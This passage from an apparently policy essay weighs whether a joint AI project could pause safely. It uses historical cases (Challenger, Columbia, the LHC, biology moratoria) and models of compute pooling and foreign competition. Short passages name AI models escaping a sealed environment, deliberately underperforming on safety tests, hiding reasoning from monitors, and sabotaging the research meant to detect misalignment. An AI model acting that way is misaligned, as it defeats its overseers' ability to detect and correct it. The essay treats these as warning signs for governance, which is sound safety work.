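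The evening before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected a temperature of about −3°C. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended in writing against launching below 12°C, the coldest temperature for which they had flight experience. NASA's booster managers challenged this advice, and Thiokol's managers reversed it over their engineers' objections. A mid-level NASA manager then decided not to tell his superiors about the dispute. The Presidential Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion. There was also none on the team that made the final decisions. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

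The investigators looked for outside pressure to launch Challenger that morning and found none. NASA had put itself under pressure with its schedule. It had promised 24 flights a year by 1990, but the nine it flew in 1985 had already strained it. Some staff were working 72-hour weeks, and technicians took from other shuttles 45 of the roughly 300 parts Challenger needed. Flights came so close together that, according to the Presidential Commission, NASA held its main safety review for Challenger while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. The review had ended by the time that shuttle's boosters came back with eroded seals.

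The shuttle's near-monopoly made this worse. National policy had designated it the main launcher for military and civilian satellites, so both groups of users were waiting for the same four vehicles. The Presidential Commission concluded that this reliance had created "a relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate", and recommended against depending on one launcher again. A joint AI project could face the same pressure if it were the only source of new models for its members' hospitals, companies and armies.

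NASA did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. In its *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the agency admitted that isolated managers, complacency and schedule pressure had together eroded safety. It replaced managers and set up a central safety office, but each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) traces the next disaster partly to the loss of NASA's rival. Without the Soviet Union, the agency could no longer justify large budgets. It kept its ambitions, including an expensive space station, and saved money by cutting the shuttle's workforce and contracting out some safety oversight. Over the decade before the accident, the shuttle programme lost 40% of its purchasing power. Race models predict that a developer without rivals will spend more of its resources on safety,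 but NASA had fewer resources to spend because its rival was gone.

NASA also had a deadline. The space station was late and over budget, and to regain the trust of Congress and the White House, the agency promised to launch a key section on 19 February 2004. Delays left it with ten flights to prepare and launch in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there was no undue pressure, but many staff disagreed, and the Board sided with the staff.

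Meanwhile, pieces of insulating foam kept breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank. The design rules prohibited this, but debris had hit the shuttle on every flight and had never destroyed it. Managers gradually came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem rather than a danger, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the "normalization of deviance". In October 2002 a large piece broke off near the point where the tank joined the shuttle. The team responsible had to find the cause, but managers let the deadline slip until after Columbia's launch.

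Foam from the same place hit Columbia's wing during its launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers noticed the strike in video footage the next morning, according to Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*. They asked for pictures of the wing from military cameras, but managers did not pursue the requests. The shuttle broke up on its return two weeks later, killing all seven people on board.

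A few months earlier, in the summer of 2002, NASA had grounded every shuttle because of a different fault. Inspectors had found cracks in metal liners inside Discovery's fuel lines, and no shuttle flew until NASA had repaired them. The cracks were new and visible, and no one could cite a history of safe flights with them. But the February deadline stayed the same, so NASA had to make up the lost months by scheduling the later flights closer together.

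### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider, on the French-Swiss border, is the world's most powerful particle accelerator. Congress cancelled a larger American machine in 1993. The only remaining competitor in the search for the Higgs boson, an important particle then undiscovered, was the Tevatron near Chicago, which worked at much lower energies. CERN's managers could stop the collider, and so could the council of member states above them.

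Before the Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, critics feared that its collisions might create microscopic black holes or other objects that could destroy the Earth. CERN commissioned two safety reviews. Most members of the group that wrote the first, in 2003, worked elsewhere, but four of the five people who wrote the second worked at CERN. The reviewers argued that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years. The critics replied that a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made by the collider could be slow enough to stay. In a companion study in 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano pointed out that very dense stars would trap even the fast black holes, and that many such stars are billions of years old.

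A panel of outside physicists endorsed the second review, and the physics was probably right. The better criticism concerned how much confidence anyone should place in a single argument. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), proposed including the chance that the argument itself contains a mistake:

risk = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

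Suppose an argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a one in a thousand chance of disaster, the total risk is about one in a million. Nearly all of that comes from possible mistakes, so a second team using a different method would reduce the risk more than the first team making its estimate more precise. Weapons scientists made such a mistake in the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test. They assumed that one form of lithium would not react, and the bomb exploded with about two and a half times the force they had predicted.

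The legal scholar Eric Johnson, in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), also objected that the physicists best able to judge the risk had careers that depended on the machine. Opponents sued in Hawaii, but the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the physics. CERN arranged more scrutiny than the Manhattan Project did, but no outside body with the power to stop the collider examined the argument.

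CERN was much quicker to stop for an ordinary engineering fault. Nine days after the first beam circulated, an electrical connection between two magnets failed. Escaping helium damaged several hundred metres of the machine, though nobody was hurt. CERN repaired or replaced 53 magnets and kept the collider shut for 14 months. Because tests had found other weak connections, managers then ran each beam at half its design energy. They planned to shut the collider again in 2012 to strengthen all the connections, but postponed this for a year because the Higgs seemed within reach. CERN found it in July 2012.

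Running at half energy let CERN do useful science with a safety margin. Its managers also had a strong reason to be careful, because another failure would have wrecked their own machine. In the black-hole case, by contrast, almost everyone at risk was outside CERN.

### Two pauses in biology

In 2011, two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of such work, had funded both. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped similar experiments for a year. In 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom.

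On 17 October 2014, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. That summer's accidents had shown that even the best laboratories made mistakes, though none had involved an enhanced virus. The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them, mostly because they were useful for public health.

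An advisory board held public meetings, and the government commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits. The pause ended in December 2017, after 38 months, when the health department introduced a panel to review such projects before the department funded them. The panel kept its membership and reasoning secret. It approved further work by both original bird flu laboratories, and the public learned of this only when the magazine *Science* reported it in 2019.

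A funder can stop only the work that it pays for and that meets its definition of dangerous research. Researchers could still use private or foreign money during the pause. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover bat coronavirus research in Wuhan, which it funded through EcoHealth Alliance. It asked EcoHealth to stop and report if any altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The NIH later said EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. A joint AI project that paused "dangerous" training would probably face similar arguments about which training counted as dangerous.

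An earlier generation of biologists had paused some experiments without a dominant funder ordering them to. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

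Nobody could enforce the request, but Berg later wrote that every laboratory had observed it. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that increased with the estimated risk. For example, riskier experiments would need weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The NIH turned these ideas into conditions for funding in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence grew that the danger was small.

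Berg helped to organise the moratorium, so he was not a neutral witness, but there is no well-known example of a laboratory breaking it. The moratorium was a request for only a few months' delay, made to a small number of laboratories that mostly knew one another, before there was much money to be made. The commercial prospects soon grew, and in early 1977, when several groups were racing to copy the insulin gene, a team at the University of California, San Francisco used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers later destroyed the results and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The moratorium is therefore good evidence that rivals can agree to a short stop, but weak evidence that they could keep to one when the potential rewards are large.

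### When the projects stopped

| Danger | Who could stop | Decision | Reasons to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb igniting the air | President, Groves | Checked and continued | War with Germany |
| A bomb no longer needed against a German one | President, Groves | Continued | War, Soviet power, curiosity |
| Challenger's cold seals | NASA managers | Launched | Promised flight rate |
| Foam hitting the shuttle | NASA managers | Kept flying | Space station deadline |
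| Cracked fuel lines, 2002 | NASA managers | Grounded the fleet | Space station deadline |
| A collider destroying the Earth | CERN's managers and council | Reviewed and started | Years of investment |
| Weak magnet connections | CERN's managers | Stopped, then ran at half energy | Search for the Higgs |
| Enhanced viruses | White House, NIH | Stopped new funding | Public health research |
| Recombinant DNA | Each laboratory | Postponed some experiments | Scientific competition |

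Single control let leaders stop everything at once, as NASA did in 2002 and the White House largely did in 2014, but it did not make them do so. In all four cases where work stopped, people could point to something specific: a crack, a burnt connection, mislaid smallpox or a named kind of experiment.

A specific warning did not prevent the Challenger disaster, though. Thiokol's engineers had named a temperature, but they worked for a contractor that wanted to please its customer, and the managers they warned were responsible for the schedule. The White House, by contrast, had authority over the NIH and no experiments of its own to protect. Independent authority seems to matter most when the people in charge have strong reasons to continue. It is not always necessary, since CERN's managers and the geneticists stopped without anyone independent making them.

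Deadlines also made stopping harder, though not impossible. NASA's leaders grounded the shuttle fleet in 2002 because they could not dismiss the cracks as harmless, but they kept the deadline, so the schedule afterwards was rushed. A project that pauses but still has to meet its original delivery date may only postpone the risk.

Stopping also required fairly little sacrifice. CERN could not have run a broken collider anyway, the NIH halted about a dozen projects for the full period, and the geneticists gave up some experiments for seven months. None of them abandoned their main goal or delayed it for years because of a danger that might not exist. A long pause in AI development would require a much larger sacrifice.

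Nine decisions are too few to estimate how often a dominant project stops, and they are not a fair sample. Inquiries document disasters, while a manager who cancels a risky test may leave no record, so the famous cases probably make organisations look more reckless than they are. Investigators also know which warning turned out to matter, whereas NASA's managers had to judge it among many that did not. The sample is biased in the other direction too, because nobody would be alive to study a project that had wrongly concluded it would not destroy the world. The cases are more useful for finding weak points in a plan than for predicting what a joint project would do.

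### Calling and ending a pause in a joint AI project

AI developers have no equivalent of the 12°C limit. In threshold experiments, groups often failed to hold back when they did not know where the danger began, and a joint project would not know either. It could still decide before each training run which observations would make it stop, such as a model reaching the internet from a sealed environment, deliberately performing badly on a safety test, or hiding its reasoning from its monitors. OpenAI's 2026 pauses followed events about as concrete as these.

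Gradual warnings would be harder to act on. Suppose outside evaluators became slightly less confident with each new model that their tests would detect deception. Every model that caused no harm would make the next one look safer, just as each safe shuttle landing made the foam seem less dangerous. The project could resist this by writing down the minimum confidence it required and reporting every exception to its governing board. NASA's top managers never heard about the six waivers. The project could also require its engineers to show that a run was safe enough to continue, whereas before Challenger's launch, the people who thought it was unsafe were expected to prove it.

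The person who calls the pause should not be responsible for the schedule. One option is a safety office with its own budget, staff and access to the models, which could stop any training run for two weeks without asking anyone. A longer pause would need the members' approval. Short stops would have to be routine and cause little disruption, because an office that expected a political crisis after every false alarm would soon stop raising alarms. MacAskill's design gives the leaders of the founding countries access to kill switches. These might work against an attempted takeover, but a head of government is unlikely to use one in response to an ambiguous evaluation result.

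A pause would also be easier to call if few people depended on the next model. The project could keep its existing models available while it stopped training, as OpenAI did for its customers, and avoid promising specific capabilities by set dates. If the rival that had justified the project's hurry fell far behind, members could vote again on its pace, so that new reasons did not quietly replace the original one as they had at Los Alamos. Staff who disagreed would need the right, which Rotblat did not have, to explain why to the safety office and the member governments.

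Ending the pause needs as much planning as starting it. If the project's director could end it alone, it might be over by the next budget meeting. If the safety office decided, it might never end, because the office's staff would take the blame for a disaster and get little of the credit for any cure the project produced. Bostrom's worry about endless postponement applies here. The virus pause had no fixed end date and lasted more than three years, whereas the geneticists had scheduled a meeting where they would have to decide what to do next.

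If a joint project stopped work on a model, it could set a review date that same day and list the tests the model would have to pass by then. The safety office would report whether the model had passed, and the members would have to vote to resume, extend the pause or abandon the model. They could also restart in a limited way, as CERN did. They could train a smaller model, or keep the new one off the internet, while engineers fixed what had gone wrong.

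## What pooling researchers and compute does to safety work and to speed

How much a pause helps depends on the research people finish during it. Supporters of a joint project expect pooled staff and chips to achieve more, because former rivals would stop duplicating work, could run larger experiments, and could let every safety researcher study the strongest models. But a merged organisation may try fewer independent approaches, lose time to coordination, and reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

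### What the labs have to pool

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The unit is one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
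| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |

A merger of the first three would have had about 4.5 million, or 2.6 times as much as OpenAI alone. But OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate it would have reached 4.5 million by itself in a little over eight months. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). So governments could add a great deal of compute to a joint project by buying capacity that no frontier lab uses.

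Safety researchers are much scarcer. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety worldwide, up from about 300 in 2022. They are spread over 67 organisations, an average of nine each. The true number may be higher, since such counts easily miss people. *Safety's rounding error* reports a rough estimate by Olson (2026), from *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work on safety, or 3.4%. It also points out that nobody has defined what counts as a safety job.

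Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported. If research takes between half and three-quarters of Anthropic's compute, safety gets 3% to 4.5% of the total, slightly below the 5% in Gan's model. This is one company's estimate of its own work in a single week, but it suggests Gan's guess was reasonable.

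A merger would not train any new safety researchers, so it could improve safety research only if it helped the existing ones do better work or led managers to move other people and chips into safety.

### Less duplication, but fewer independent approaches

Competing labs keep their research secret, so nobody knows how much of it they duplicate, but some waste is visible. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind was holding some researchers to noncompete clauses of six to twelve months, during which they received their normal salaries but had no work. A joint project would have no reason to pay scarce experts not to work.

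Researchers may also become more productive when they work near others in their field. *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), by Enrico Moretti, found that American inventors produced more patents after moving to a city with more inventors in the same field. Moretti's estimate implies that tripling the size of the cluster raises each inventor's output by about 8%. He also found that after Kodak's decline roughly halved the high-tech cluster in Rochester, New York, inventors at other companies there became about a fifth less productive. That drop is several times what the general estimate implies, so Rochester may have had other problems too.

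Even 8% is probably too much to expect from a merger of AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in the same city, and their staff meet socially and change employers, so a merger would remove the secrecy between them but not bring them much closer together.

Work by larger groups may also be less original. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They called a paper disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the older work it built on. As teams grew from one person to 50, papers fell by 70 percentiles on this measure, software by 50 and patents by 30. The same people did less disruptive work when they joined larger teams, so differences between researchers don't fully explain the result.

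Researchers dispute the size of this effect. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that longer reference lists distort the measure. After correcting for this, they find that team size makes very little difference, and that the relationship turns slightly positive for teams of eight or more.

Either way, the finding is about teams, and a large organisation can contain many small ones. The Manhattan Project worked on several ways of enriching uranium while also producing plutonium, because its leaders didn't know which approach would work. A joint AI project could likewise pay separate groups to pursue different ways of controlling a model.

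It is less certain that its managers would keep paying for all of them. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Cunningham, Ederer and Ma studied what happened to experimental drugs after a larger company bought their developer. Development was about 23% less likely to continue if the buyer already had a competing drug. Some of those buyers wanted to protect their existing sales. A joint project's managers would not have that motive, but they would still have to decide whether to fund two teams that appeared to be solving the same problem.

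Cutting one of those teams can be a mistake even when each looks unpromising. If three methods of detecting deception in a model each have an independent 20% chance of working, trying all three gives a 49% chance that at least one works. A project that put everything into one method would have to raise that method's chance from 20% to 49% to do as well. But if the three labs are all trying the same method without telling each other, merging them loses only a check on the result.

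### Larger experiments and the trouble of running them

Some discoveries are hard to make with small models. Epoch AI notes that a few changes to training methods may account for much of the measured progress in efficiency, and that these changes help more as compute grows. A lab that tested one of them with little compute could wrongly conclude that it was useless. Safety methods may likewise work on a small model and fail on a large one, or the reverse.

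But safety experiments probably don't need three labs' worth of chips. Anthropic's 6% safety share, applied to half of the compute it had at the end of 2025, would be about 36,000 H100 equivalents. That is more than twice the 16,000 H100s Meta used to train Llama 3 405B, one of the largest models of 2024. So a single company's safety allocation is already large enough for ambitious experiments. A lab that wanted three times as much could raise the share from 6% to 18% without merging.

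Studies of research funding suggest that concentrating money usually brings diminishing returns. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2020) reviewed 92 papers and found that most of the arguments favoured spreading grants more widely. Much of the evidence showed that larger grants produced the same or fewer results per dollar. For example, *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) found that the impact of Canadian scientists' work grew more slowly than their funding.

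These studies mostly cover grants to individual researchers and small groups. They provide little evidence about work with a high minimum cost, such as building a particle collider or training a frontier model, because neither can be done with many small, separate grants. However, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can each already afford to train frontier models, so the case for pooling is stronger for countries and universities that cannot.

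A larger organisation also takes more effort to run. Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 research projects funded by the US National Science Foundation and found that projects involving more universities did less to coordinate their work and reported fewer results. A joint project spread over several countries and formerly separate companies would have the same difficulty, and security rules would also limit who can talk to whom.

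The chips would also be hard to combine. OpenAI relies mainly on Nvidia chips, DeepMind mainly on Google's own, and about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 was Amazon's Trainium2. Software written for one kind often needs substantial changes to run well on another. Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's chips also belong to cloud companies, which a merger of the labs would not include. The combined project could run many experiments at once fairly soon, but it would need more time before it could run a single very large one.

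### Access to the strongest models

Letting more safety researchers study the most capable models is probably the clearest potential gain, because competition directly restricts this access. Labs use their best models internally before releasing them, so independent researchers often have to study weaker ones, and their results may not apply to the most capable models.

Secrecy limits what even invited researchers can publish. In late 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic gave METR a great deal of internal data, then redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said these confidential details could help other developers move faster. Redacting them is reasonable for a company with rivals, but it keeps other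 safety researchers from checking METR's conclusions.

In a joint project, safety staff from every former company could see such evidence. The project would still hide it from outsiders if it feared a foreign competitor, and it might hide more than companies do now. Academics and independent evaluators could have less access than they do today, unless the founders guaranteed them a place in the project.

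Giving safety researchers better access can also speed up capabilities work, because the same discovery often helps both. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on people's ratings of their answers to align them with what users wanted. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method made models better behaved and much more useful, and it helped turn them into commercial products. A joint project that gave every alignment researcher its best model should therefore expect some of their work to make the next model stronger.

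### Whether people or compute limit research

The effect of pooling compute depends on how much AI research is short of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula in which

speed of progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Labour includes work done by people and by AI systems, which use research compute to run experiments. Each input makes the other more useful, since testing ideas takes compute and designing worthwhile experiments takes labour. Tripling compute alone multiplies speed by 1.64, tripling labour alone multiplies it by 1.83, and tripling both triples it.

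Under this formula, a company that spends its budget efficiently should put 45% of it into compute. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, of which about $8 billion, or 42%, went on compute. The close match suggests that neither compute nor talent is the only bottleneck. It doesn't prove this, because the rest of the budget paid for things such as data as well as staff, and companies don't always spend efficiently.

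There is a similar argument over METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Tadepalli replies that Anthropic would also have had good reason to give its faster researchers more compute for experiments. Allowing for that extra compute would bring AI's share below half.

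Tadepalli infers this increase from Anthropic's incentives, whereas METR saw non-public internal data. But both accounts suggest that a merger would speed up research. It would combine people and chips in about the same proportions as before, so neither would run short, as long as the staff were not all working on the same ideas.

### What three pooled labs could do

Gan's model gives a way to estimate how much faster a merged lab might be. Gan assumes that the pace of capability research grows as the square root of the compute it uses, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. If a lab puts a share x of its compute into this research instead of x₀, the length of the takeoff period, T, satisfies

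e^(γT) = 1 + √(x₀/x) × (e^(γT₀) − 1).

Gan sets x₀ at 50% and T₀, the length at that share, at 18 months. The growth rate γ means that research capacity doubles every 12 months, which simplifies the formula to

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50%/x).

For example, halving the research share to 25% lengthens the period only from 18 to 22 months, because the lab's compute keeps growing during that time.

Gan does not model pooling, but the formula can illustrate it. If three equal labs merged and lost nothing to coordination, tripling the compute would have the same effect as tripling x. With unchanged shares, the right-hand side would become 1 + 1.83/1.73, or 2.06, and the period would shrink from 18 months to about 12.5.

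Safety research needs a second formula. In Gan's model, half of a lab's safety learning comes simply with time, and the other half grows as the square root of the share of compute given to safety. If it grows with the amount of compute instead, then relative to one lab before the merger,

speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety compute ÷ the old lab's safety compute).

With three times the compute, learning is 1.37 times as fast. But the project has 12.5 months instead of 18, so it finishes with about 5% less safety knowledge than one lab would have alone.

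The merged project could instead keep the original pace. Research would then need only 17% of its compute, a third of the previous share, and the other 33 points could go to safety, raising safety's share to 38%. The project would have 23 times the safety compute of one old lab, and safety learning would be about 2.9 times as fast. Customers would receive the same share of compute as before.

The table adds the risks that follow from Gan's formula for danger. The last column uses Gan's original assumption that safety learning depends only on the share of compute, so pooling alone does not help safety learning.

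| | Research share | Safety share | Takeoff period | Safety knowledge at the end | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if pooling does not help safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three racing labs | 50% | 5% | 18 months | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Merged, same shares | 50% | 5% | 12.5 months | 0.95 | 74% | 85% |
| Merged, same pace | 17% | 38% | 18 months | 2.9 | 13% | 36% |

The same merger could leave the risk almost unchanged or cut it by more than four-fifths, depending on how the managers use the extra compute. If pooling does little for safety research, merging and keeping the old shares is worse than not merging. Raising the safety share from 5% to 6% would be enough to make up the lost 5% of safety knowledge, but it would not reduce the risk much. The large reduction in risk comes from moving a third of the project's compute out of capability research.

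These percentages depend on Gan's assumed 75% for a full-speed takeoff, and on the assumption that one project is exactly as dangerous as three labs moving at the same pace. The labs also don't have equal compute. Merging with DeepMind and Anthropic would give OpenAI 2.6 times its own compute instead of three times, and the period would be about 13 months.

Coordination problems could cancel some of the speed-up. Forethought expects a centralised project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative than several competing ones. These problems would have to waste about 42% of the project's research output to cancel the speed-up entirely, since 58% of √3 is about 1. A badly run merger might waste that much, but its overheads would probably slow down safety research as well, so deciding to go slower would be better than relying on inefficiency.

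Pooling therefore probably shortens timelines unless the project's managers choose otherwise. They would have more freedom to choose between speed and safety than any separate lab has, but a project that governments founded to beat a foreign rival would be under pressure to take the 12.5 months.

### What labs could share without merging

Much of the gain in safety knowledge does not require a merger. If the three labs stayed separate but published all their safety findings immediately, and their safety compute worked as well apart as together, each would learn 1.37 times as fast and still have the full 18 months. They would finish with about 44% more safety knowledge than the merged project that kept its old shares, and the risk would be about 57%. Some of that improvement would disappear because labs in Gan's model race harder when development becomes safer.

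The actual benefit of publishing depends on how much the labs' findings overlap, and would be zero if all three had discovered the same things. Labs already publish some safety work, and Forethought suggests that competition encourages this because publishing can make a company look more responsible than its rivals. The greater difficulty is that some findings would also help a rival build a better product, a problem American nuclear operators seldom faced.

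Labs could share access to models more selectively. A company might let a few safety researchers from a rival work in its offices on an unreleased model, after the two companies agreed on what the visitors could report. This would give the researchers some of the access they would have in a merger, without handing over the model. The visitors would still take home what they learned, so each company would need some trust in the other.

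Labs could also move compute into safety under a common rule. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies record how they use every chip and publish the totals. In their example, the share of a company's compute used for capability research falls from 66% to 20%, and most of the compute serves customers. They argue that basic records would be too easy to manipulate once companies had a reason to cheat, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported that Anthropic also considers compute one of the easier things to verify.

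If such a rule had separate labs devote the same shares of compute as the merged project, 17% to capability research and 38% to safety, the takeoff period would last about 25 months instead of 18. Even if the labs kept all their safety findings private, each would end with about 2.6 times the baseline safety knowledge, compared with 2.9 times for the merged project. If they published everything, each would have about 4 times the baseline.

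On these assumptions, the merged project's main advantage is finishing almost seven months sooner. That matters if a rival outside the agreement is catching up, or if people are dying of diseases that better AI could cure. If neither is urgent, separate labs could do about as well under a rule that they obey.

### When AI does most of the research

The argument for pooling scarce experts weakens as AI systems do more of the experts' work. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervised that work.

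AI systems can do some safety research too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A strong model performs worse when trained under weak supervision than when trained on correct answers, and the researchers measured how much of that gap a better method could close. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in roughly a week. A team of AI agents closed 97% over 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute.

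Any frontier lab could afford that many times over, so it would not need a merger to get more labour of this kind. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Choosing the right question and recognising a wrong answer may become the scarce skills. A joint project could bring together the few people who are best at this, but it would also combine the work they had to check, so each reviewer would have as much to read as before unless many of the findings were duplicates.

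Pooled compute, by contrast, would speed up research more once AI systems provide the labour, because extra chips would supply both more researchers and more experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, progress would then rise in direct proportion to compute, because the two exponents add up to 1. If Gan's formula used direct proportion instead of a square root, and still gave 18 months for a single lab, the three pooled labs would finish in about 10 months with the same share of capability research. They could still keep the 18-month pace by cutting that share to 17%, but they would be more tempted not to.

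METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, so outsiders cannot judge how strong it is.

Automation may also help capability research more than safety research. AI agents improve fastest at tasks with a clear score, and much capability work can be scored, for example by how quickly the training code runs. Whether a model is hiding its intentions is harder to score, because nobody has known correct answers to check against. If a joint project gave its agents the tasks they did best, its capabilities could advance faster than its safety knowledge, even with generous safety funding.

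Automation would also make the loss of independent approaches more serious. Thousands of copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, whereas three groups of people in one organisation can still disagree. If that model were misaligned, it might also sabotage the research meant to reveal the problem. Competing labs have different models that could check each other's work. A joint project could preserve this check by training two or more families of models separately, though it would have to pay for the extra training, which its budget office would probably see as duplication.

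## Pressure from countries and programs outside the project

A joint project that moved chips from capability research to safety would advance more slowly, and it could keep to that pace only while every outsider stayed behind. Its closest competitors would probably be Chinese companies, but an American company that refused to join or a secret program run by a member state could also race it.

### How long a lead lasts

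Suppose that the project is seven months ahead of the nearest outsider and stops capability research. If nothing else changes, the outsider draws level after seven months. But it may not have to do all seven months of work itself. It can read what the project has published, hire people who know the project's methods, or use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It may also work faster once it sees a chance to catch up. Roughly,

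longest safe pause = (lead − months of work saved by theft and copying) ÷ outsider's speed,

where a speed of 1 is the outsider's pace before the pause. If copying saves the outsider two months of work and it then works 25% faster, the project can pause for 5 ÷ 1.25 = 4 months. A project that wanted any margin would have to restart sooner. If spies copied the project's newest model, the outsider would have an equally good one at once, though it would still need chips to run it and researchers to improve it.

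The outsider could also slow down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part obtained from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If the American part supplied half of the outsider's progress and the project cut it off, the outsider's speed would halve and a seven-month lead would last 14 months. Pausing alone would not have this effect, because the outsider could keep copying existing models until it caught up.

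The United States began to test this in November 2026, when the Commerce Department introduced a new rule and American companies tried harder to stop distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both as attacks on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the rule restricts access to data centres abroad and that the two measures are already delaying a flagship model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, normally makes a major release every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

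That would be consistent with a speed of about 0.5, but a company that releases models less often may improve them more with each release. It is also too early to know whether the restrictions will hold.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single capability score for each model. By this score, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. With the same copying and speed-up as in the example, the project could pause for less than two months if the gap were four months, and for almost ten if it were 14.

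The scores are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159. But Epoch AI gives K2.6 a range of 148 to 159 and GPT-5.5 Pro a range of 156 to 167, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than seven points.

Government testers have found a similar lag. According to The Decoder, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had seen, was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI also thought the gap was widening. In its own report, DeepSeek compared the model with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which would imply a gap of only a month or two.

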